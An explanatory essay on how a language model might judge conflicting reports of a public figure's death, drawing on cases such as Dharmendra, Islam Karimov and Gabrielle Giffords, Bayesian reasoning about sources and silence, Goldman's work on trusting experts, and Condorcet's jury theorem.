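# Can a language model learn to judge conflicting sources, such as contradictory reports of a public figure's death?

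## When one article says a person is dead and another says alive

Many people now use language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to find out what has happened in the world. The articles behind a model's answers do not always agree. For example, one newspaper may announce a public figure's death while another carries a denial, and the model has to tell its user which is right. Researchers who study AI reliability want to know whether a model can learn to weigh such reports on their merits or mostly learns to repeat the more common version.

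Take two invented articles about an invented politician, Edda Korvane.

> *Meridale Courier*, Tuesday 3 March. Edda Korvane, who served as transport minister for nine years, died on Monday night at St Brannoc's Hospital, a member of her staff told the Courier. She was 71.

> *Northgate Post*, Wednesday 4 March. Edda Korvane is alive and recovering from an operation, the former minister's office said on Wednesday. A spokesman called the reports of her death false and hurtful.

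### How such a pair comes about

The Courier's article may be a hoax, made up for money or for fun. If so, other outlets probably won't have reported the death, whereas every large newsroom normally reports a well-known person's death within hours. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) dismissed a claim in October 2026 that the podcaster Ethan Klein had died because no established outlet had reported it. Sometimes there is more direct evidence. Elmas's (2025) *Celebrity death hoaxes alive and thriving on social media*, written for the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck, describes a Facebook page that posted a picture of the actor Jason Statham beside a coffin in July 2025, on the same day that an Albanian newspaper carried a photograph of him looking well next to a footballer. Satire is a milder kind of hoax that readers can recognise by the label on the original site, but the label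 is lost when people copy the story. Gulf News' *9 lives?* traces a 2010 rumour of Adam Sandler's death to a satirical hoax generator, from which entertainment blogs took it up as breaking news.

An honest premature report starts differently, when a newsroom trusts a source who is wrong or speaks too early. These reports tend to be about people already in hospital and to rely on an unnamed source, like the staff member in the Courier's article. The mistake becomes clear later, when the family speaks and the newsroom deletes or rewrites the story. Checking whether other outlets have reported the death doesn't help here, because large outlets make this mistake too, often several at once.

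Now suppose the Northgate Post had printed its article on 20 February. Both articles could then be accurate. An accurate report that someone was alive on day *a* shows only that they died after *a*. An accurate report that they had died by day *d* shows that they died on or before *d*. The two reports contradict each other only if *a* is the same day as *d* or later. Here *a* and *d* are the days the claims refer to, which can be well before the articles were published and which a web page may not show.

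Both articles can also be right if they are about different people named Edda Korvane. A reader can tell by comparing age, office, home town and photograph, and should be wary of an article that gives only a name.

The last possibility is a false denial. On 28 February 2026, after Israeli and American strikes on Iran, Israel's Channel 12 was the first to report that the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead, and other Israeli media repeated the report, citing Channel 12. Kerala Kaumudi's *Iran's supreme leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei killed in Israeli airstrikes?* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister had replied that, to his knowledge, Khamenei was alive. A foreign ministry spokesman also called him safe, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster that covers Iran. Early the next day Iranian state media confirmed the death, some hours after Donald Trump had announced it, as Fortune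 (2026) reported. The foreign minister may not have known of the death, so his denial was not necessarily a lie. A denial is more credible if the person issuing it has no reason to hide a death and if it comes with something checkable, such as a live appearance. The confirmation from state media was especially credible because it contradicted what Iranian officials had been saying.

Simple rules therefore fail. "Believe the newest article" works for an outdated report and for a premature one that the family has since corrected. It fails for a hoax, which is newer than the last ordinary news about its victim, and would have failed for several hours with Khamenei. "Believe the family or the office" fails when the denial is false. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that a good answer to conflicting search results in general depends on why the sources differ.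 They want a model to prefer recent sources when others are out of date, disregard a source that is wrong, and reconcile answers that concern different things, such as two people with the same name. In the search results for 458 questions, their annotators found 62 conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 due to misinformation. They suspect that search engines push most false pages out of the top ten, but warn that the proportions reflect their choice of questions. Probably few of those questions were about breaking news, where false reports are most likely to appear in the results.

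### Why a death is a convenient test

A person is either dead or alive, so no intermediate answer is correct. Death also happens on a particular day and is permanent. A reliable sighting on Friday therefore refutes a report that the person died on Monday, but a death on Friday casts no doubt on a sighting on Monday. The matter is usually settled within days by a funeral, an official notice or the person's own appearance. This gives researchers the ground truth they need, which is the fact as established by something other than the reports being judged. Few other disputes in the news have all these features; whether a minister's policy failed, for example, may stay contested for decades.

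A model that judges conflicting reports of deaths well might still do badly on disputes that are never resolved, or in which both sides are partly right.

### Dharmendra, November 2025

The Indian film star Dharmendra, aged 89, was in Breach Candy Hospital in Mumbai on 11 November 2025 when news outlets wrongly reported that he had died. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, later listed the outlets. India Today cited confirmation from his team. Its sister channel Aaj Tak reported that he had died in the hospital, and ABP News, Zee Business, Business Standard, Outlook, Hindustan Times and the Hindi service of the news agency UNI ran similar stories. The chief minister of Uttar Pradesh sent condolences, as did the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, according to New India Abroad's *Reports killed Bollywood star Dharmendra; reality didn’t*.

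Within hours Dharmendra's daughter Esha Deol wrote on Instagram that he was stable and recovering, and The Hitavada's *Dharmendra ‘stable and recovering’, stop spreading false news* (2025) carried her statement the next day. The outlets deleted their posts or turned them into "health updates". Dharmendra went home on 12 November, and Aaj Tak apologised on 13 November. The Tribune's *Trolls target TV anchor Anjana Om Kashyap after Dharmendra's fake 'death' report* describes how angry viewers were by then spreading fake posts about the death of one of the channel's presenters. A newsroom's error had set off a deliberate hoax that produced the same kind of text.

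On 24 November Dharmendra did die, at home in Mumbai.

The evidence available in the first hours was very similar in both episodes. On 11 November, Indian media reported the death, members of Dharmendra's team confirmed it (which The Wire also mentions), and prominent people paid tribute. On 24 November, the Reuters report in The Star, *It's confirmed ... Bollywood superstar and tough-guy icon Dharmendra Deol dies at 89* (2025), again relied on local media and had no official word from the family. The National's *Bollywood star Dharmendra, a legend of Indian cinema, dies aged 89* (2025) added an obituary posted by the director Karan Johar, who is close to the family. Measured by official confirmation, the true report was hardly better supported than the false one. The difference was that a denial followed the first report and last rites followed the second. In the first hour of either day,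 the right answer was "reportedly, but the family has not confirmed it".

The articles still online can mislead anyone who reads them without their dates. In August 2026, the Alt News page still carried the verdict "False" on the claim "Actor Dharmendra has passed away". The verdict was correct when the site gave it, but the claim has been true since 24 November. New India Abroad's article correcting the false reports describes him as recovering at home. It also dates those reports to "late November", so a reader who compares it with the genuine obituaries could conclude that the obituaries were the hoax. Ford's (2025) obituary for the German broadcaster DW, *India*, would not help such a reader because it doesn't mention the earlier false reports.

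### The growth of AI-made death hoaxes

Software can now write an article like the Courier's in seconds and add a picture. The Statham post was one of many. Elmas describes dozens of Facebook pages that falsely claimed celebrities had died in accidents and together drew tens of millions of views. The posts led to websites full of advertising. One of these sites carried an invented statement in which Statham's family confirmed sad news and asked for privacy, the sort of confirmation a cautious reader would look for.

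Jackie Chan has repeatedly been the subject of death hoaxes. Gulf News lists an August 2025 story that he had drowned in a Beijing flood, which came with an AI-generated picture, and another round of false reports in September 2026. Between the two, an image appeared of him on a supposed deathbed, which Smith (2025) wrote about for Newsday in *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes*. The computer scientist Walter Scheirer told Smith that Chan's age, 71, makes the rumours easier to believe. The AI Incident Database records that in June 2026 the Indian actor Doddanna went to the police over a fake death post. A claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies appeared the same month.

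The size of the rise in death hoaxes is unknown. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter, an American journalism organisation, told Smith that he had seen such hoaxes accelerate as image and video generators improved, but this is an expert's impression, and the existing counts cover fabricated news more broadly. Silverman (2025), in *Celebrity slop*, identified more than 100 foreign-run Facebook pages that used AI to spread false claims about celebrities. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced a network of 340 pages, run largely from Vietnam, with 355,296 posts since 2025 and 3,919 on its busiest day. They checked stories from the network's Canadian-news pages, which had published 5,894 posts, and found 54% false or unsupported. The operators reuse one template for different public figures and run the same story on many pages, so fifty pages reporting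 the same death may all repeat one person's invention.

Fakes also make true denials less convincing. In March 2026 rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found signs of AI in a video that seemed to show him lying on rubble: two rescue workers merged into one another and a third vanished. When Netanyahu then gave a real press briefing, social media users claimed to see six fingers on his hand and took the briefing for a fake. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said the risk "cuts both ways". A live appearance used to be nearly conclusive evidence that a person was alive, but it is now somewhat less conclusive for someone who sees it only on a screen.

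### What a language model does with the two articles

Developers train a language model to predict text. They collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each term in the sum is a penalty that grows as the probability the model gave the actual token falls.

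After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as questions with good answers or pairs of answers that people have ranked. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters, and it turns a program that continues documents into one that responds to requests.

The model's stored knowledge is what it retains from all this training. This knowledge is held in the parameters and stops at the date of the last training text. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the user's question and any documents from a search. Fetching those documents and adding them to the context is called retrieval. A model whose training text ended on 15 November 2025 could at best have stored that Dharmendra was alive and that reports of his death were false. He died nine days later, and the model could get that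 information only from its context.

A model may have to judge between the Courier and the Post at three points. The first is during training, if both articles are in the training text. Nobody asks a question at this stage, and both articles change the parameters, so judging would have to mean learning more strongly from one than from the other. The second is when both articles are in the context and the user wants to know whether Korvane is dead. The third is when the model can search, and may either answer from what it has or first look for a statement from the hospital. When a report is an hour old, deciding to search again, or to tell the user that it is too early to say, may matter more than how the model weighs the two articles.

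### Which is true, and which would a reader expect to see written?

A model can predict its training text as well as possible without learning which claims are true. Suppose that the words "Edda Korvane is" occur in 100 training documents, followed by "dead" in 70 and "alive" in 30, and that nothing earlier in the documents helps predict which word follows. If the model gives "dead" probability p and "alive" probability 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, whether or not Korvane is dead, and even if the 70 documents are copies of one hoax.

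In real documents, earlier words can help the model predict whether "dead" or "alive" comes next. If the newspaper's name comes first, the model can learn to predict "dead" after *Meridale Courier* and "alive" after *Northgate Post*. It has then learned what each paper prints, not what happened at St Brannoc's Hospital. Even a model with a perfect record of the facts should predict "dead" in the middle of a hoax article about a death, because that is the word the article would use.

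But the facts also affect the rest of the text. If Korvane died, later articles will mention her funeral and refer to her in the past tense, whereas if she lived, they will quote her. A model that has settled on the right version predicts those articles better, so training to predict text puts some pressure on it to get the facts right as well as to imitate what people write. We can't work out how strong that pressure is from the formula alone, so we need experiments to measure it.

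Fine-tuning pushes the model further towards the truth, since people reward answers they consider correct. But they can only reward what they can check. On the morning of 11 November 2025, a conscientious person who checked Indian news sites might well have marked "Dharmendra has died" as the right answer, although he was still alive.

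## How much weight a single source deserves

The person who checked Indian news sites on the morning of 11 November relied on outlets that are right about most deaths. How much trust an outlet deserves depends on its credibility, which is how likely its reports on a given kind of matter are to be correct. For deaths, credibility depends mainly on how often the outlet reports deaths that have happened and how often it reports deaths that have not. A site that reports every real death within minutes still has low credibility if it publishes ten false death reports for each true one.

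A source's reliability has to be defined for a particular subject, because a source can be reliable on one subject and not on another. A government may publish accurate train timetables but false bulletins about its president's health.

Plausibility, popularity, formal style and official status are also easy to mistake for credibility. Plausibility is a property of the claim, since the death of a woman of 95 is more plausible than the death of a woman of 30, whoever reports it. Popularity is the size of a source's audience, and pages full of invented deaths can have an enormous one. A formal style, with a dateline, a named hospital and a quoted spokesman, is easy to fake. Official sources usually have access to the facts, but sometimes they also have a reason to hide them. All four may accompany credibility often enough for a model to learn them as shortcuts, and only experiments can show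 which ones it uses.

### One report from two sources

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a report should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give the rule in this form. For a report of a death it reads:

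P(dead | report) / P(alive | report) = [P(dead) / P(alive)] × [P(report | dead) / P(report | alive)]

P(dead | report) is the probability that the person is dead, given the report. The left side is the odds of death after the report, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the person is dead divided by its probability if she is alive. The report raises the odds of death if this ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it equals 1.

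In this example with invented numbers, Edda Korvane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on a given day, so the odds of her death before any report are 1 to 9,999. If she died, a wire service (an agency that supplies news to other outlets) and a hoax site would each report it with probability 0.9. But the wire service falsely reports her death on one day in a million, and the hoax site on one day in a thousand.

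If the wire service reports that she has died, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.000001, or 900,000. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1/9,999 gives odds of about 90 to 1, which is a probability of 98.9%. If the hoax site publishes the same sentence, the ratio is only 900, the odds are about 0.09 to 1, and the probability is 8.3%. The hoax site's report should still raise the reader's estimate more than 800-fold, but the result is low because the starting probability was only 1 in 10,000.

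The false-report rate depends on the person and the day. Newsrooms make few mistakes about healthy people, but they write obituaries of the old and ill in advance and sometimes publish one by accident. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention an obituary of the elder George Bush that Der Spiegel published online in December 2012, years before he died. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man of 89 in hospital has a 1 in 50 chance of dying today, and that a usually careful outlet has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly reporting his death. After one report, the probability that he has died is about 79%. His death was 200 times more likely beforehand than Korvane's, but the report leaves more doubt because honest mistakes are so much more common when someone is seriously ill. Dharmendra's case in early November was of this kind.

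A reader often does not know how careful a site is. Suppose an unfamiliar site is equally likely to be as careful as the wire service or as careless as the hoax site. When it reports Korvane's death, the probability that she is dead rises to about 15%, while the probability that the site is careful falls from 50% to about 8%, because careless sites publish so many more false death reports. If a funeral then confirms the death, the probability that the site is careful returns to 50%, since both kinds of site report real deaths equally often. If Korvane instead appears alive, it falls to about 0.1%. People seem to reason similarly. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people revise their view of a source according to how expected its claim is.

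### Denials and silence

Suppose Korvane's family then denies the report, and such a denial is 16 times more likely if she is alive than if she is dead. (The ratio is finite because some denials are false.) The denial lowers the odds that she is dead by a factor of 16. The probability of death is then about 85% if the report came from the wire service and about 0.6% if it came from the hoax site.

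With the wire report alone, the odds that she is dead are 90 to 1, or a probability of 98.9%. Suppose hours then pass and no other outlet reports the death. The probability of such silence is 0.01 if she is dead and 0.99 if she is alive, so the likelihood ratio is 1/99. The odds drop to about 0.9 to 1, and the probability of death to about 48%.

Silence has this force only when other outlets would have reported a real death. They would nearly always do so for a head of state. For a retired schoolteacher, silence might have a probability of 0.98 if she is dead and practically 1 if she is alive. The ratio is then 0.98, and the probability that she is dead stays at 98.9% after rounding. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought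 he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but newspapers had given the change little space. Goldberg thinks the friend's reasoning would have been sound if the question had been whether a team had traded its star player.

Goldberg, whose work Pedersen and Kallestrup build on, sets five conditions for inferring from a source's silence that something did not happen. The source must cover the matter, reliably find out and report facts of that kind, have had enough time to do so, and have reported nothing. The person drawing the inference must also be someone whom a report would have reached. A language model with ten search results in its context can easily fail this last condition, because fifty newspapers may have reported the death on pages that the search did not return.

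Young and colleagues argue that when people are asked about something they would like to deny, but are reluctant to lie, they tend to say nothing, so their silence is evidence that it is true. In one of their studies, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on the effects of a tax reform. Participants took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have wanted to say. They took it as stronger evidence when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, and when the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal. A Bayesian model using the starting assumptions of a separate group of 49 people accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers, although fitting eight averages is not a demanding test. By the same reasoning, "no comment" from Korvane's office should raise the probability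 that she is dead, unless the office never comments on her health.

Multiplying likelihood ratios in sequence is correct only if each ratio accounts for the evidence already considered. Families seldom announce that a relative is alive unless someone has reported the relative's death, so the ratio of 16 for the family's statement must apply to days when such a report is circulating. The ratio may also depend on which source reported the death, since a family might respond to a wire service but ignore a hoax site.

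The error can be large. Suppose the wire service reports Korvane's death, the family denies it, and the other outlets then stay silent because their editors saw the denial. The editors would have dropped the story whether Korvane was dead or alive, so their silence isn't evidence either way, and the probability of death is still 85%. Multiplying everything, including the silence, would wrongly give about 5%.

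### Islam Karimov, August and September 2016

On 28 August 2016 Uzbekistan's cabinet announced that President Islam Karimov was in hospital. The next day his younger daughter, Lola Karimova-Tillyaeva, wrote that he had had a brain haemorrhage, and the news agency Fergana, citing anonymous sources, reported that he had died at 15:35. His office denied the report within hours and called his condition stable, according to bne IntelliNews' *Uzbek President Islam Karimov reportedly dies* (2016). Arkady Dubnov, a Russian specialist on Central Asia, said his own sources confirmed the death, according to The Moscow Times' *Tashkent Denies Death of President Karimov, Assumed Successor Reportedly Arrested* (2016). The Times of Central Asia wrote that on 31 August Karimova-Tillyaeva suggested on social media that her father was alive and could recover.

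On 2 September the cabinet said that Karimov's condition was critical. Reuters, citing three diplomatic sources, reported that he was dead, and the Turkish prime minister offered condolences on television. RFE/RL's *'Karimov Has Died.' Wait, 'He Didn't Die!'* describes the rest of the day. Reuters and the Financial Times published obituaries hours before any official confirmation. In the evening the Russian agency Interfax sent an alert that the Uzbek government had announced the death. Reuters and the German agency dpa repeated the alert, and then all three withdrew it. Interfax blamed a "technical error". Uzbek state television confirmed the death that night. Outside media had reported it first, Reuters by some hours and Fergana by four days.

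It is harder to say whether these reports were right. The official time of death was 8:55 p.m. on 2 September, which would make them all premature. But RFE/RL reported that the Finnish neurosurgeon Juha Hernesniemi, who was at Karimov's bedside on 28 August, later said the president was by then "in practical terms" already "brain dead". Fergana later changed its claim to say that doctors had declared him clinically dead, according to Eurasianet. Even the start of the illness is uncertain. *Uzbek cabinet says Karimov 'critical,' amid reports of his death* records that the cabinet dated his admission to hospital to 24 August, whereas The Moscow Times' *Finnish Doctor Sheds Light on Uzbek Leader's Demise* (2016) puts the stroke on 27 August. Whether Karimov was dead between 28 August and 2 September depends on what one counts as death, but describing him as "stable" was much more clearly misleading.

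The government's denial deserved little weight because the government had reason to issue it whether Karimov was dead or alive. Independence Day fell on 1 September, and World Politics Review's *The Death of Islam Karimov and the Unraveling of Authority in Uzbekistan* (2016) describes a week in which officials struggled to control the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a government denies a reported death with probability 0.9 if the president is alive and 0.6 if he is dead. The denial is then only 1.5 times as likely if he is alive as if he is dead. In the Korvane example, a denial like this would lower the probability of death after the wire report from 98.9% to 98.4%, whereas the family's denial lowered it to 85%.

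Fergana had interests too. Daniil Kislov, an Uzbek exile, ran it from Moscow, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. An exile may be quick to believe bad news about the ruler of the country he left. But *With Karimov Ailing, What Next for Uzbekistan?* notes that Fergana was the first to report that Karimov was in hospital, which the government then confirmed. One correct report is modest evidence of reliability, but this one is more relevant than most because it concerned the same man in the same week and probably relied on the same kind of informant.

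Ordinarily, several days without a report from most large outlets would be strong evidence that a head of state had not died. It was weaker evidence in Karimov's case because reporters could not reliably find out what was happening in a closely guarded hospital, so Goldberg's second condition failed. Some people looked for evidence that did not depend on anyone's word. The Moscow Times' *A Death Foretold* (2016) mentioned reports that workers were cleaning the streets of Samarkand, Karimov's home city, and preparing the cemetery where his brothers and mother lay. DFRLab's *Schrödinger's President* (2016) checked where pictures of supposed funeral preparations came from by comparing them with an older photograph of a mosque. Such preparations were strong evidence against a recovery but weaker evidence that he had already died, since officials might begin them for a man who was certain to die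 soon.

### Goldman's advice to laypeople

A reader who cannot check firsthand whether a public figure has died has to judge the people reporting it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a general version of this problem, in which a layperson with no usable opinion on a subject must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests, and track record.

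Laypeople have trouble judging experts' arguments because these rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can check. But he thinks laypeople can still learn from how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers all the other's points and the other does not, the first probably knows more. Suppose the Courier replied to the Post by naming the doctor who signed Korvane's death certificate, and her office merely repeated that the story was false. Even a reader who could not check the certificate would then have more reason to believe the Courier. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. This warning matters even more for web pages, now that software can produce a polished rebuttal of anything.

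A system that has only text can do much of this comparison. It can tell whether the Post's article responds to the Courier's, whether either paper explains how its informant knows, and whether the details are consistent, but it cannot telephone St Brannoc's to check.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree or an accreditation are vouching for its holder. A model can read that a newspaper belongs to a press council, but this is only another claim in text, and a hoax site can print the same words. Counting how many other outlets agree is easy, but the count is hard to interpret because many of them may have copied one report.

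A source's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may not be bias, because companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. But readers should still discount a favourable result somewhat if a drug company paid for the study. For a death report, a model can often work out the interests from general knowledge. A page covered in advertising earns money from clicks whether or not the story is true, and an authoritarian government may want time to arrange a succession before announcing a death. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to notice, because there are no unbiased sources to compare it with.

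### Who keeps the record?

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. But laypeople appear unable to check it, because they would need to know the right answers, and by definition they do not.

His reply is that a statement only experts can check at one time may be one that anyone can check at another. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can conclude that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Anyone can check a reported death much sooner, usually within days.

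But the record that counts is how often a source's death reports are correct. On the numbers above, a site that declared every public figure alive every day would be correct 99.99% of the time and would be useless. Suppose the wire service and the hoax site each follow 100 people with Korvane's risk of dying. Each would correctly report about three deaths a year, but the hoax site would also invent about 36 a year, while the wire service would make a false report about once in 27 years. A few months of checking would be enough to tell them apart.

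The objection is harder to answer for a model than for laypeople. Laypeople can see an eclipse for themselves, but a model with only text can only read reports that the eclipse or the funeral took place. It has to trust some sources to judge the track records of others. If the trusted sources make the same errors as a bad source, the bad source will appear to have a good record.

This circularity is less of a problem because real events leave traces in the writing of people who had no wish to agree. The outlets that wrongly reported Dharmendra's death withdrew their stories, and the Uzbek government, which had denied Karimov's death, later announced it. A forger would struggle to fake such admissions from every side and keep them consistent for years. Once there is good reason to trust some sources, a model can use them to check others, much as, in Goldman's account, proven experts can vouch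 for people they have trained or know.

This works only for cases that events settle. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing experts. Goldman himself concedes that a layperson will only occasionally know the experts' track records. Deaths are among the easier cases, but Karimov's official time of death still conflicts with his surgeon's account.

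The record also needs dates. Without them, a model would count India Today's premature report of Dharmendra's death as correct and Alt News as mistaken. The record must also attribute each report to the right source, since anyone can put the Courier's name above an invented article. A model that has only the pasted text can't look for the story on the newspaper's own site, as a reader with a browser could.

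## Counting sources, and learning from their agreement which are reliable

A reader who knows nothing about the record of the Courier or the Post can still see what other outlets have reported and go with the consensus, the answer that most of the available reports give. If seven outlets report that Edda Korvane is dead and three report that she is alive, the consensus is that she is dead, whichever outlets they are. Under the right conditions, counting reports this way works very well.

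### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 1/2, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

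Suppose three newspapers report independently on whether Korvane has died, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With eleven such newspapers it is right 98.8% of the time.

Adding sources that are usually wrong makes the majority less accurate. If each newspaper is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 24.7% of the time.

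Copying removes the benefit. If one newspaper is right 80% of the time and ten others reprint its report, the majority of the eleven is right exactly when the first newspaper is, which is still 80% of the time.

The condition that p is above 1/2 is also too weak. The site that declares everyone alive every day easily meets it, but a thousand such sites would all be wrong on the day Korvane died. Later versions of the theorem therefore require each voter to be right more than half the time both when she is dead and when she is alive, and they require independence in each case. For news reports, this independence means that, given the facts, an error in one report does not make the same error in another more likely.

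### Sources that share their evidence

Newspapers can make the same mistake without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that votes are independent just because the voters did not influence each other. Suppose a hospital receptionist confuses two patients and tells fifty reporters, who each phone separately, that Korvane has died. All fifty articles will then repeat the receptionist's mistake.

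The theorem still doesn't apply if we treat the receptionist's mistake as one of the given facts. The remaining differences between the reporters may well be independent, but when the hospital gives out false information, each reporter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the condition on p fails. The encyclopedia entry describes the general problem that taking more shared circumstances as given makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that everyone does better than chance in all of those circumstances.

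A newer theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann avoids the problem by assuming only that the circumstances help voters at least as often as they mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability can't exceed the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the hospital's statements are right 95% of the time and every reporter relies on them, a thousand reporters can't do better than 95%.

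### How many votes a good source deserves

Condorcet gave every voter the same p, but newspapers differ. Suppose a source is right with probability p whether Korvane is dead or alive. Its report that she is dead then has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), and by Bayes' rule the ratios of independent reports multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source in effect casts a vote with the weight

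w = log(p / (1 − p))

The logarithms are natural. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the one with the larger total weight is more probable, and no other way of combining the reports is right more often. Otherwise, the total for death also includes the logarithm of the prior odds of death.

A source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10. One 95% source therefore outweighs two 75% sources that contradict it, by 2.94 to 2.20, and is right in 68% of such disagreements. Three 75% sources that contradict it outweigh it, by 3.30 to 2.94, and are right in 59% of such disagreements.

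A source that is right half the time has a weight of 0. A source that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so its report that Korvane is dead is evidence that she is alive. Simple majority voting is the special case in which every source has the same positive weight. When the weights differ, a few reliable sources can outweigh a less reliable majority.

### Gabrielle Giffords, January 2011

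On 8 January 2011 a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, shot the American congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in the head. According to MediaPost, NPR, the US public radio network, announced on its 2 p.m. Eastern newscast that she had died, although she was in surgery. NPR was the first to report her death, and CNN, Fox News and The New York Times soon followed (Poynter, 2011). Within half an hour all three cable news networks carried the headline, according to the Associated Press (2011), and CBS interrupted a women's college basketball game with the news. Poynter (2012) also lists Reuters and the Huffington Post among the outlets that reported her death.

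Someone who counted outlets that afternoon could have found seven large ones that agreed. But Reuters and CBS had quoted NPR, and CNN had repeated NPR's report, according to Mediaite's *In Rush To Get It First, NPR, CNN Get It Wrong*. ABC's website showed a banner announcing the death for about ten minutes, and the head of ABC News told Next TV that the banner relied on other outlets. Fox News and The New York Times reported the death after NPR did, but these accounts don't establish where they got the news.

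NPR itself had two sources. This Is Tucson reported that the news director of a Phoenix radio station had heard of the death from someone in the county sheriff's department, and an NPR correspondent in Washington had heard of it from someone in Congress. The sources looked independent because they worked in different branches of government, but both were wrong. They had probably picked up the same rumour, or had each assumed that nobody could survive such a wound.

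A single person with better access corrected the report. A reporter named Robbins had learned that Giffords was alive and in surgery, and he called the editor on duty at NPR. When she cited her two sources, he replied that they were not good enough because his source was an eyewitness. NPR stopped the report after airing it once. At about 2:35 p.m., CNN began reporting that officials at the scene said Giffords was alive.

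Local outlets were not always accurate either. Poynter praised the local press in Arizona for holding back, but This Is Tucson names the Arizona Daily Star among the outlets that briefly repeated the false report.

Some invented numbers show how counting copied reports as independent can mislead a reader. Suppose Giffords's wound made her death and survival equally likely, and NPR's report was 19 times as likely if she was dead as if she was alive. The report then raises the probability of death to 95%. If the other six outlets merely followed NPR, their reports don't change that probability, and an eyewitness account that is 100 times as likely if she is alive lowers it to 16%. A reader who treated the seven reports as independent would multiply seven 19s together, get odds of nearly 900 million to one that she was dead, and still be almost certain of it after hearing the eyewitness.

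### When does a second report add anything?

Goldman discusses this problem through a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they always agree with him, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs. Goldman gives a formal version. Let X and Y be two sources that both report a death. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is

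[P(X reports | dead) / P(X reports | alive)] × [P(Y reports | dead, X reports) / P(Y reports | alive, X reports)]

The first bracket is the weight of X's report alone. If Y repeats everything X reports, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's report adds no evidence. Y's report also adds none if Y repeats only some of X's reports, say 40%, as long as Y is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector of X.

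A source that repeats another's report adds weight if it is more likely to repeat a true report than a false one, so it doesn't have to be fully independent. For example, the Northgate Post might get the story from the Courier but call the hospital before printing it. If the Post prints 90% of the Courier's true death reports and 30% of its false ones, its article triples the odds that the person is dead. A reporter who saw the body would also add weight, because their evidence did not come through the Courier.

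Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. He says, for example, that a layperson should not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

The philosopher John Pollock replied that people who know of no connection between two experts may assume by default that there is none. Counting sources would then be reasonable until someone found evidence of copying. Goldman answered that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third party, so independence is a poor default. Goldman seems right about breaking news. Most newsrooms subscribe to the same few agencies and watch each other's output, so it is safer to assume that their reports are dependent unless an article cites evidence of its own.

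David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) argues against the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, though he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. He thinks Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption, and that this mistake matters for how people should treat rumours.

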